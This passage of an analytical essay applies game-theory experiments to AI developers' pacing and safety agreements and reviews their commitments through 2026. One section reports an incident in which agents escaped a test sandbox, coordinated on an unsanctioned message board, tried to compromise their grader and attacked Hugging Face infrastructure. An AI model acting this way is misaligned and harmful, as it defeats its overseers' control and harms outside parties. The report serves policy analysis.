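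That average covers very different results. In one experiment where cooperation was an equilibrium, 86 per cent of players began by cooperating, and in another almost nobody did. If payoffs are rescaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 4 and mutual defection 2, as in the earlier example, a player who cooperated alone got 1.3 in the first experiment and lost 14 in the second. The equilibrium condition leaves out the payoff from cooperating alone because it assumes that the partner starts by cooperating, which a real player can't be sure of.

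Suppose a company thinks its rival will either follow the grim strategy or race from the beginning. With the payoffs used earlier (4 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 5 for a lone racer and 0 for its rival), the company needs this much confidence to hold back:

| Value of the next period compared with this one | Chance that the rival follows the grim strategy must be at least |
|---|---|
| 33% | 100% |
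| 50% | 67% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 29% |
| 90% | 11% |

Dal Bó and Fréchette find that this kind of threshold predicts behaviour better than the equilibrium condition. When players needed to be more than 50 per cent sure that their partner would cooperate, they cooperated about as rarely as people who play only once. When they needed less confidence, 56 per cent cooperated in the first round, but the rate was high only when the threshold was very low. If the two companies valued the next period at a third of this one, an agreement would be possible in theory but would have almost no chance of working in practice.

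People also needed practice before the chance of future rounds strongly affected their cooperation. For one set of payoffs, the survey's estimates imply that raising the chance of another round from about 10 to 90 per cent increases cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent among people starting their first game, and from 20 to 81 per cent among those starting their fifteenth. Developers won't get 15 attempts at a pacing agreement, so cooperation in their first attempt may depend less on how much they value the future than the theory suggests.

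Players whose last partner had begun by cooperating were also 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next game, usually with a different partner. A modest agreement that works, such as one to share reports of attacks, might therefore make developers more willing to try a bigger one, though a failed agreement might discourage them.

### Accidents and second chances

Most players in these experiments followed one of three plans: always defect, copy the partner's last move, or use the grim strategy, which ends an agreement at the first accident. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber added accidents to see whether people would adapt. Their 384 participants at Harvard had a seven in eight chance of another round, and in the main sessions the computer reversed one move in eight. Players knew when it had reversed their own move, but they saw only what their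 partner's move turned out to be, so they couldn't tell an accident from a betrayal.

Cooperating meant paying a cost to give the partner a larger benefit. When the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, the only equilibrium was for both players to always defect, and players cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds. When the benefit was 2, 2.5 or 4 times the cost, cooperation was also an equilibrium, and players cooperated in 49 to 61 per cent of rounds. In these sessions, about two-thirds of players kept cooperating after their partner's first defection.

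Fudenberg and colleagues also varied the error rate while keeping the benefit at four times the cost:

| Moves reversed by the computer | Rounds with cooperation | Kept cooperating after partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| One in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| One in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Reversing one move in 16 did no measurable harm. Two players using the grim strategy would have reached their first accidental defection after about eight rounds on average, or about four at the higher error rate. Most people instead waited for two or three defections before punishing, and many said afterwards that they had assumed the first was a mistake. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. Another team later repeated the experiment successfully, according to FORRT, a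 project that tracks replications.

Fudenberg and colleagues show that a partner can exploit such leniency. If a player punishes only after two defections in a row, the partner can defect every other round and never be punished. The researchers looked for participants who did this but found no significant number. They also looked for people who cooperated once and then defected for good, hoping to pass it off as bad luck. Some participants described doing this, but again there were too few to detect.

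That is encouraging, but participants took an average of 1.3 seconds over each decision. A company with a month to decide and lawyers to advise it might notice that its rivals always overlook the first missed deadline. Participants also knew exactly how often accidents happened, whereas a developer has to guess how many of its rival's lapses are accidental and may guess in its own favor.

An estimated 14 to 23 per cent of players always defected, even in the sessions where cooperation was an equilibrium, although this earned them little. If companies behaved like the players, a group of six would have a 21 to 40 per cent chance of containing no company that always defected.

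### Groups that are only as good as their worst member

In 1990, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment in which one uncooperative player can lower everyone's pay. Each player picks a number from 1 to 7, which represents effort. A player's pay rises with the lowest number in the group and falls with the player's own number. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* uses a version in which everyone earns $0.90 if all choose 7. If anyone chooses 1, a player who chose 7 loses $0.30. A player who chooses 1 earns $0.30 whatever the others choose.

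This is a stag hunt with seven options instead of two. Whenever all the players choose the same number, they are in equilibrium, so the theory permits the best outcome, the worst and everything in between. With Weber's payoffs, choosing 7 beats choosing 1 if there is at least an even chance that everyone else will choose 7 and the alternative is that somebody chooses 1. The next table sets the confidence this requires beside results that Weber collected from several studies of such games:

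| Players in the group | Groups | Confidence needed in each of the others | Lowest choice in round five was 7 | Lowest choice in round five was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 50% | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 71% | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 87% | 0% | 80% |
| 14–16 | 7 | About 95% | 0% | 100% |

The seven largest groups are from the original experiment, and in all of them the lowest choice was 1 from the fourth round on. The smaller groups are more relevant to AI developers, but their results are hardly more encouraging. Adding a third player cut the success rate from 86 to 18 per cent, and no group of six in the table reached even the middle of the scale. Amodei's confidence that he and Hassabis could work something out is reasonable for a pair, but it would be much less reasonable for the six companies that signed the White House accord.

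Weber tried to solve the problem by growing large groups from small ones. Two people played until they had settled into a routine, and others then joined, almost always one at a time, until there were 12. In nine sessions, the newcomers had seen the group's earlier results. The lowest choice stayed at 7 all the way to 12 players in three of these groups, fell to 1 in three, and ended up in between in three. It also fell to 1 in all three sessions where newcomers knew nothing of the group's past, and in all five groups that started with 12. The experiment had 204 participants.

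This suggests starting a safety agreement with two developers, publishing their record of compliance and admitting others gradually. However, future members in Weber's experiment didn't play until they joined. Developers outside the agreement would continue training models, and the first two might not be willing to hold back in the meantime.

Talking before play also helps. Equilibrium theory doesn't predict this, because players can ignore messages that are free to send and not binding. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) put 252 people into 28 groups of nine. Some groups played the game in which the lowest choice counts, and others played one in which pay depended on the group's middle choice, so one low number did no damage. In 16 of the groups, every player announced a number before each round, and the screen showed how many players had announced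 each number. Messages made the best equilibrium easier to reach, and people usually did what they had announced.

Aumann objected that a player in a stag hunt would promise to hold back whether or not it meant to. In these experiments, people seem to believe such promises more than he thought they should, and to keep them. When one player in a pair could send the other a written message before moving, most pairs in a stag hunt reached the better equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, the senders usually promised to cooperate but rarely did. Promises therefore seem to work when the sender would want to keep them if the other side believed them, so it is important to know which game the developers are playing.

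Weber cites other experiments in which large groups had difficulty coordinating even though they could communicate. *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (Blume, Kriss and Weber, 2016) notes that pairs in a stag hunt regularly succeed when messages are free and compulsory. When messages are costly and optional, people tend to wait for somebody else to send one. Chief executives may likewise prefer that a rival be the first to offer publicly to slow down, because the offer may upset investors. A government could address this by asking every developer to state its intentions on the same day.

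### A danger point that nobody can locate

Players in these coordination games know exactly how much they would lose in a bad outcome and which choices lead to it, but AI developers don't know how capable a model has to be before it could cause a catastrophe. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg have studied a similar problem in climate change, where a group has to cut emissions by enough to avoid a tipping point. Their 2014 paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, reports that uncertainty about where the tipping point lies can destroy cooperation, while uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be doesn't affect it.

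Suppose ten companies can avoid a disaster by together giving up 150 units of progress, or 15 each. Each unit a company gives up lowers its payoff by 1, and the disaster would lower every company's payoff by 30. If all ten know that the threshold is 150 and expect the others to do their share, each does its own share, because giving up one unit fewer would gain it 1 and lose it 30.

Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 140 and 160, with equal probability, and the companies together give up 160 to be safe. A company that gives up one unit fewer raises the chance of disaster by one in 20. Its expected loss is 1.5, more than the unit it saves, so the agreement still holds. If the range is 130 to 170, giving up one unit fewer raises the chance by only one in 40, an expected loss of 0.75. The company gains by giving up less, and so do the other nine. The total falls until disaster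 is certain, and then nobody has a reason to give up anything. The agreement stops holding when the range is wider than 30 units. If each company would lose either 20 or 40 in a disaster, with equal probability, the average loss is still 30 and that limit doesn't change.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction with groups of ten students, varying how precisely they knew the threshold. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the uncertainty was small but almost always crossed the threshold when it was large, with a sharp change in behaviour at the dividing line. Players also proposed targets and made pledges before they contributed. The proposals, pledges and contributions were closely related when the threshold was known, but when it was uncertain, people pledged less than they had proposed and contributed less than they had pledged.

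Climate negotiators don't know exactly where the dangerous threshold lies. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell attribute the Paris Agreement's two temperature goals, 1.5 and 2 degrees, to deep uncertainty about where the danger begins. AI developers are probably worse off, because they don't agree on how to measure the distance to the threshold. Better science could narrow the range of uncertainty, but the experiments suggest that narrowing it from very wide to fairly wide would achieve nothing.

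An agreement could instead set an artificial threshold, such as a score on a particular test, and penalize any developer that exceeds it. Developers would then know where this threshold was, even if they disagreed about where the real one was. But it would restore the incentives of a known threshold only if the penalty was as certain as the disaster was in the experiment. And if the artificial threshold was set in the wrong place, every developer could comply and the disaster could still happen.

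### Silence and fines

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the theory of unravelling in "Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?" (2021). One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or kept quiet. The other then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. In equilibrium, everyone with a number above 1 reveals it, because the guessers take silence to mean the number is 1.

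Players with high numbers did reveal them, but those with low numbers often kept quiet. Silence benefited them because the guessers were not suspicious enough of it and guessed too high on average, as the silent players had correctly expected. When players received feedback after every round, the guessers learned to be more sceptical.

A customer of an AI company seldom gets that feedback. If a developer leaves a test out of its report, the customer may never learn the result, or even know that the test exists. The guessers at least knew that there was a number and that the other player had seen it. The experiment therefore probably understates how much a developer can hide by saying nothing, and strengthens the case for a list of compulsory tests.

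In theory, a heavier penalty in the inspection game leads inspectors to inspect less and leaves the breach rate unchanged. Heiko Rauhut tested this in "Higher Punishment, Less Control?" (2009), in which participants could steal money from one another and inspectors could pay to catch them. Heavier punishment reduced inspections, as predicted, but it also reduced theft, contrary to the theory. In "Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making" (2009), Rauhut and Marcel Junker argued that people react to the size of the fine without fully working out how it will change the inspector's behaviour.

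This is good news for a safety agreement if companies behave like Rauhut's participants. But a company that thinks further ahead than they did, or that records when inspectors visit, could come closer to the equilibrium.

Daniele Nosenzo, Theo Offerman, Martin Sefton and Ailko van der Veen compared fines with bonuses in "Encouraging Compliance" (2014). Fines deterred breaches, which theory predicted for their game because a fine gave the inspector more reason to inspect. In the inspection game described earlier, the breach rate would likewise fall from 10 to 2 per cent if the inspector also kept the fine of 40. It would rise to 18 per cent if the inspector instead had to pay a bonus of 1 to each developer it found complying, because inspections would be less attractive.

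In the experiment, bonuses had a much weaker effect than predicted, so rewarding compliant developers is less risky for a sponsor than the equation implies. Letting an evaluator keep the fines would be riskier outside the laboratory, where it might invent a breach to collect one.

### A race between companies, played online

Few experiments have modelled a race between AI developers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people recruited online played companies developing a technology. In each round, a company chose safe or unsafe development. As in Han's evolutionary models, safe development moved it forward one step and unsafe development 1.5, and unsafe development also had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the players did not know when it would end. The company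 ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and the two split it if they were level.

A company that developed unsafely risked a setback that wiped out its earnings, but only if it had won or tied. If it was unsafe in every round, the chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the session, and the chance was proportionately lower if it was unsafe less often. Two companies that were always safe could expect to earn 59 each, compared with about 27 each if both were always unsafe at the 60 per cent level and about 7 each at the 90 per cent level.

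Fernández Domingos and Han worked out the equilibria among four simple strategies. When the risk of a setback is 10 or 60 per cent, companies start unsafe and stay that way. At 90 per cent, they start safe and copy each other, so both remain safe. This is because an unsafe pair is no longer stable: one company could play safe in the first round, fall half a step behind and let the other win, earning about 17 with no risk of a setback, instead of 7.

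Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two hypotheses in advance, and neither held up among the 338 people whose choices they analysed. Unsafe choices were as common at 90 per cent as at 60, and people who disliked risk in a separate test were no safer than anyone else.

They then searched the data for other patterns and found that people responded to their rivals. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen unsafely. Players took more risks when they were behind and fewer when they were ahead. This resembles *Racing to the Precipice*, where weak teams take risks and strong ones can be careful, except that here the same person could do both within a few minutes.

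These patterns came from an exploratory analysis and need to be confirmed by another experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure. That may be right, but the experiment didn't test what happens when the pressure falls, because every session had the same two rivals and the same prize. Players also saw each other's choices after every round. Since they tended to copy unsafe choices, openness might spread risk-taking as well as restraint, and a version that hid the rival's choices could test this. Finally, a setback hurt only the company that caused it, so the experiment didn't cover catastrophes that would ruin both companies, including the one that had fallen behind.

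### What happens around a table

Role-play exercises can include secret projects, spying, alliances and governments that lose patience, all of which these experiments leave out. In Intelligence Rising, teams act as governments and AI companies, choose policies and investments, and negotiate while the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, describes what facilitators observed in 43 games over four years. Races were destabilizing, and players reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity was often critical, because a team could lose its lead if a rival stole its technology. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game.

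This role-play evidence is weaker than a laboratory result. Nobody has written down the payoffs, so there is no equilibrium prediction to test, and the organizers have not run a second set of games with only one rule changed. The observations come from the facilitators, who also help decide the consequences of each move. A facilitator who expects races to end badly may unintentionally run games in which they do. Players also know that they are there to learn about AI risk, and they don't lose a job or a fortune if their company fails in the game.

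Still, role-play has predicted real decisions better than one might expect. Kesten Green (2002) gave people disguised descriptions of six real conflicts and asked them to predict how each had ended. Game theorists were right 37 per cent of the time, and people relying on unaided judgement 28 per cent. When groups acted out the same conflicts, their decisions matched the real ones 64 per cent of the time, although most of the participants were students. Acting a part seems to bring out reactions that are hard to foresee just by thinking about the conflict.

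Green, however, could compare his role-players' choices with what had happened, and he gave them a short list of possible decisions. Nobody knows how the AI race will end, so we can't tell whether the 43 games resemble it. The games are more useful for finding ways an agreement could fail than for estimating how often it would. If, for example, a team playing a government discovers that it can move a banned project to an ally's territory, the drafters of a real agreement can close that gap without knowing how many governments would try it.

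### From students to company boards

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students who made decisions individually and for small sums. Those in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiments earned an average of $22. Such choices may not predict how a board of directors would decide about billions of dollars.

The size of the stakes may matter less than it seems. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments in 1999 and found no replicated study in which higher pay alone had eliminated violations of rationality. Higher pay helps when a task rewards effort, but trying harder doesn't always lead people to the right answer. However, none of those experiments offered a billion dollars, and stakes that large would also justify hiring advisers.

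Experience also seems to matter less than one would expect. In "Laboratory Experiments: Professionals versus Students" (2015), Guillaume Fréchette reviewed 13 experiments that had used both groups. In most of them, the professionals' behaviour led to the same conclusions about economic theory as the students' did. One exception concerns coordination. David Cooper (2006) asked experienced managers and undergraduates to lead a group out of a bad equilibrium in a game like Van Huyck's. Both could do it, but the managers did it faster. The collapse of large student groups may therefore exaggerate how badly a group of companies would do with somebody competent in charge of the agreement, although nobody holds that position among rival developers.

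Companies also decide as groups, which can behave differently from individuals. Tim Wildschut and colleagues (2003) reviewed 130 comparisons of groups with individuals in games where the players' interests partly conflict, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and found that groups were generally more competitive. In an experiment on coordination games with 825 participants, however, Francesco Feri, Bernd Irlenbusch and Matthias Sutter (2010) found that teams did much better than individuals. If a company gains most by racing while its rival holds back, its board might therefore cooperate less than a student in an experiment would, but it might coordinate better if both companies prefer to hold back together.

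The experiments also leave out features of companies that could matter more than who is playing. Developers know who their rivals are, hire one another's staff and can sign contracts, and their boards answer to investors. The cooperation rates in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often companies would cooperate. The effects of changing a rule are more likely to carry over, particularly those that have appeared with many different payoffs and groups of people, such as the effect of changing how much a player loses by cooperating alone.

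Practice is the hardest feature of these experiments to carry over to agreements between AI developers. John Kagel and Peter McGee (2016) had individuals and two-person teams play a series of prisoner's dilemmas, each with a known number of rounds. The teams cooperated less than the individuals at first, but soon cooperated more. In their recorded discussions, they worked out that cooperation would benefit them and that the other team would see this too. The teams could recover from a bad start because they had more games to play. If developers are as wary at first as these teams were, their distrust could end a pacing agreement before they had learned anything from it.

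## What AI developers have signed and how far they have complied

AI developers have gained practice with smaller agreements since 2023. They have exchanged reports of attacks, tested each other's models, given outside evaluators access to their offices and made written promises to governments. In most of these arrangements, a company that failed to comply would risk little more than its reputation. Companies have attached more conditions to the promises that would slow them down more.

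### Reports of attacks and reports of capability

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement that lets them share three kinds of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The first is flaws in their models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The second is threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help develop biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

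The agreement is voluntary and restricted to members. The Forum has announced no way to check whether a member is holding something back, and no penalty for doing so.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had told each other about security flaws and shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It also planned to try sharing information with frontier developers outside the Forum. Elon Musk's xAI was not a member when the members signed the agreement.

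The Forum did not publish how many reports members had sent, who had sent them or what anyone had changed as a result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether all six members shared generously or one did and the other five free-rode. Gordon and colleagues' model predicts that companies will share nothing if sharing is voluntary, but by the Forum's account AI developers have shared something. The model does not include repeated dealings, whereas these companies deal with each other and face the same attackers year after year.

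The members also share an interest in stopping other companies from copying their models. In distillation, a company trains its own model on another model's answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing signs of distillation by Chinese competitors through the Forum. Each of them loses money when a competitor copies its model, so they had reason to cooperate even without any concern for public safety. Even so, uncertainty about antitrust law limited what they would tell each other.

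A company has less reason to share news of its own capabilities, which could help a rival catch up, and antitrust law also discourages it. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that sharing technical details of cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that this assurance does not necessarily cover discussion of capabilities, release dates or the pace of development. The Forum's update gives no example of a member warning the others about a dangerous capability in its own model. Perhaps no member has done so, or the Forum considered it too sensitive to mention.

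### Rivals and outsiders as evaluators

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards turned off, and both published their results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own Claude models to help with simulated misuse, such as planning a terrorist attack, while OpenAI's o3 did better. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more but made more mistakes.

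A rival developer has the skill to test a model properly and a strong incentive to find its flaws. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic let the other test an unreleased model, and neither promised to repeat the exercise. The relationship was also fragile, since at about the same time Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, although it said that safety testing could continue.

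Embedded evaluators see more. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei promised them desks, badges, company computers and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI each described what they had put in place, Anthropic in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

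| | Anthropic's promise in September | METR at Anthropic, October | Four assessors at OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Like that of internal risk teams | Employee-like, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| **Redaction** | Sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| **Publication** | No editorial control by Anthropic | Anthropic has no veto | Independent, but OpenAI can request a delay |

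METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is one of OpenAI's four assessors, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is also an evaluator for Anthropic, whose other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

A right to request delays in publication could matter a lot for pacing agreements, which hold only if rivals learn of a breach in time. If an evaluator found a secret training run and waited two months to publish, rivals would have two months less to respond. The agreed scope of the evaluation matters too, since an evaluator allowed to study only a model's behaviour might never see how much computing power the company is using to train the next one.

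Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, thinks neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, because both have intellectual property to hide and protecting it makes access expensive and annoying. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said independent auditing would remain a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" step until companies settle and publish the measures they are committing to. Neither company has announced a penalty for restricting an evaluator's access. The evaluator could complain in public, which would embarrass a company that had boasted of its openness.

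METR's policy has been not to take payment from developers for its evaluations, which avoids a conflict of interest over fees, but it still depends on them for access. It works inside both companies, which makes it the closest thing the industry has to a common auditor. In November it reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Rivals could not have worked that out from Anthropic's releases alone. But the finding is a weak test of METR's independence, because Anthropic was going public the same month and might not have minded investors hearing that its research was speeding up.

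### How well companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight promises to the White House, including to test their models before release and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored each company on public evidence that it had kept these promises. The average score was a little over half of the available marks, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The average for protecting weights was 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on this promise, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent.

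A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence of security, so a company that scored zero may still have some. Companies have a good reason not to describe their defences in detail. But rivals need evidence too if they want to know whether a company is keeping its promise. An outside evaluator could confirm the security without publishing the details.

At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised governments that they would set limits on severe risks and would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep it within those limits. Twenty companies eventually signed, and 12 had published frameworks by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored those 12 against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that copied the best existing practice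 on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Few of the frameworks specified a capability level at which the company would pause, although pausing is the part of the Seoul promise that would restrain a company most.

These marks are for what companies wrote, and a company could follow a weak framework faithfully or ignore a strong one. There is less evidence about conduct, but in one case a company kept its promise late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published the first safety document for it about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The companies had not agreed on a penalty for lateness, so the accusation was the main consequence.

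Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that states mostly promise what they would have done anyway. If AI companies had also mostly promised what they would have done anyway, and had documented doing it, they would have scored much higher than 50%.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers have made their safety commitments depend partly on what their rivals do. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, whether the company adopted its measures depended partly on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Anthropic's 2024 policy also had an escape clause.

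A clause like this works as a trigger strategy, but the companies have never agreed on what triggers it. Suppose company A can't see company B's safeguards, wrongly assumes that B has none, and relaxes its own. Company C may then relax its safeguards in response to A, even though B was careful all along. OpenAI's duty to announce a change would at least let everyone see when such a chain of responses had started.

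Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped a commitment, in place since 2023, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its rivals did. The new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular risk reports. Anthropic said it made the changes because its tests no longer showed clearly whether a model had crossed a danger level, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest security requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

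Critics thought the company was abandoning its best-known promise just as keeping it might have become expensive. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told TIME the change showed that safety methods were not keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

According to TIME, Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. These are close to the conditions under which a firm slows down alone in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. In the model, however, everyone can see who is ahead and how large the hazard is. Anthropic's leaders would have to judge both, and their company would lose money if they concluded that the conditions held.

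By June 2026, Anthropic was planning to bring together governments, researchers and rival companies to work out whether a coordinated slowdown was possible, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* calls Anthropic's offer to slow down if its rivals did too "a pledge that never has to be kept" because one rival will always refuse.

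### The incident of July 2026 and the calls to slow down

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their isolated test environment while the company was measuring how well they could exploit software flaws, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Roughly 95 per cent were running an internal research model and the rest GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them, and hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training, slowing other development and suspending work on its next model, Astra.

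OpenAI did this without waiting for its rivals, so a developer can evidently slow down alone after a bad enough scare, at least when the scare is its own. Under most of the models in earlier sections, evidence that AI agents are harder to control than expected should make every developer more cautious, because it raises everyone's estimate of the hazard. Amodei urged his competitors to react this way, writing that every frontier company should "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them".

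In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier companies wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. A public list of names can show each company that people at its rivals share the concern.

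In his essay of 12 September, Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind about speed because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He had thought a slowdown pointless in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, whereas he called the current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight". On this view, an extra year or two is now worth more because safety research can make better use of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the safety line moves faster.

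The first of Amodei's three steps, embedded evaluators, was the only one Anthropic promised to take regardless of what others did. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which would require the participation of rivals and probably the government. Such an agreement could set checkpoints, so that a model able to exploit software flaws at a certain rate would have to pass alignment tests before development continued. It could also limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments. The options ranged from banning a few obviously dangerous uses, which Amodei thought the most feasible, to limiting the overall rate of development, which he thought the hardest.

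Amodei's rivals endorsed his plan to slow frontier development within hours, though in different terms. Altman agreed to embedded evaluators and said "we will do the same", and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Hassabis said that the essay pointed the right way but that its details needed work. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from public release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

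Musk's version could make an agreement harder to sustain. If companies keep developing at full speed but release less, each can see even less of what its rivals have. It also would not have prevented the July incident, in which most of the agents were running a model that OpenAI had never released.

### What Anthropic did by itself in November

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, set out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks before they train, use or release a new frontier model. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models and could stop dangerous ones. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Models above a given level of capability would have to meet matching safety standards. A company would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to build the next one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*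 (2026) puts this wait at about 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend.

Anthropic also took some steps without waiting for a law. It moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. It was transferring more than 100 technical staff to safety and related work, in addition to the dozens it had already moved. It also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into better ones, though safety and security research can continue.

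Two weeks is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants Congress to require. If a company needs 180 days to develop each model and the wait adds to that, a 14-day wait would reduce the number of new models per year by about 7 per cent, and a 60- to 90-day wait by 25 to 33 per cent. The true reduction would be smaller in both cases because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. The gap between the two waits is roughly what one would expect from a company that wants everyone to slow down but fears losing ground if it goes first.

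*Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can audit the delay. Only Anthropic knew the original date, will know when training begins and decides when its safeguards are good enough. Meanwhile, it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. But Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic had already told prospective investors in October that it had put off training a new model by more than a month. This makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law therefore provided a penalty for lying, which no safety agreement has yet done, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay anything in future.

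Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal within hours of Amodei's. They want a limit on how much more intelligent than humans an AI system may be, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Developers would raise the limit in stages as they showed that their safeguards worked. If developers could measure it, a fixed limit could give them the known threshold that helped players cooperate in the tipping-point experiments. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate it differently and that their results are hard to compare. The proposal gave government no role and set no consequences for a company that exceeded the limit, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

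### Does pacing protect the companies that are ahead?

Anthropic has been accused of trying to use safety rules to protect its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself when Amodei is both proposing the rules and running the leading company. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, complained in the Los Angeles Times' report that a few powerful laboratories in one country would decide how fast everyone could advance.

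The details of the plan partly support this charge. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a leader that is slightly ahead waits for its rival to catch up. Amodei, by contrast, wants a coordinated slowdown "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so the leader would slow down but keep its lead. That makes the plan easier for Anthropic to accept and harder for the developer in second place.

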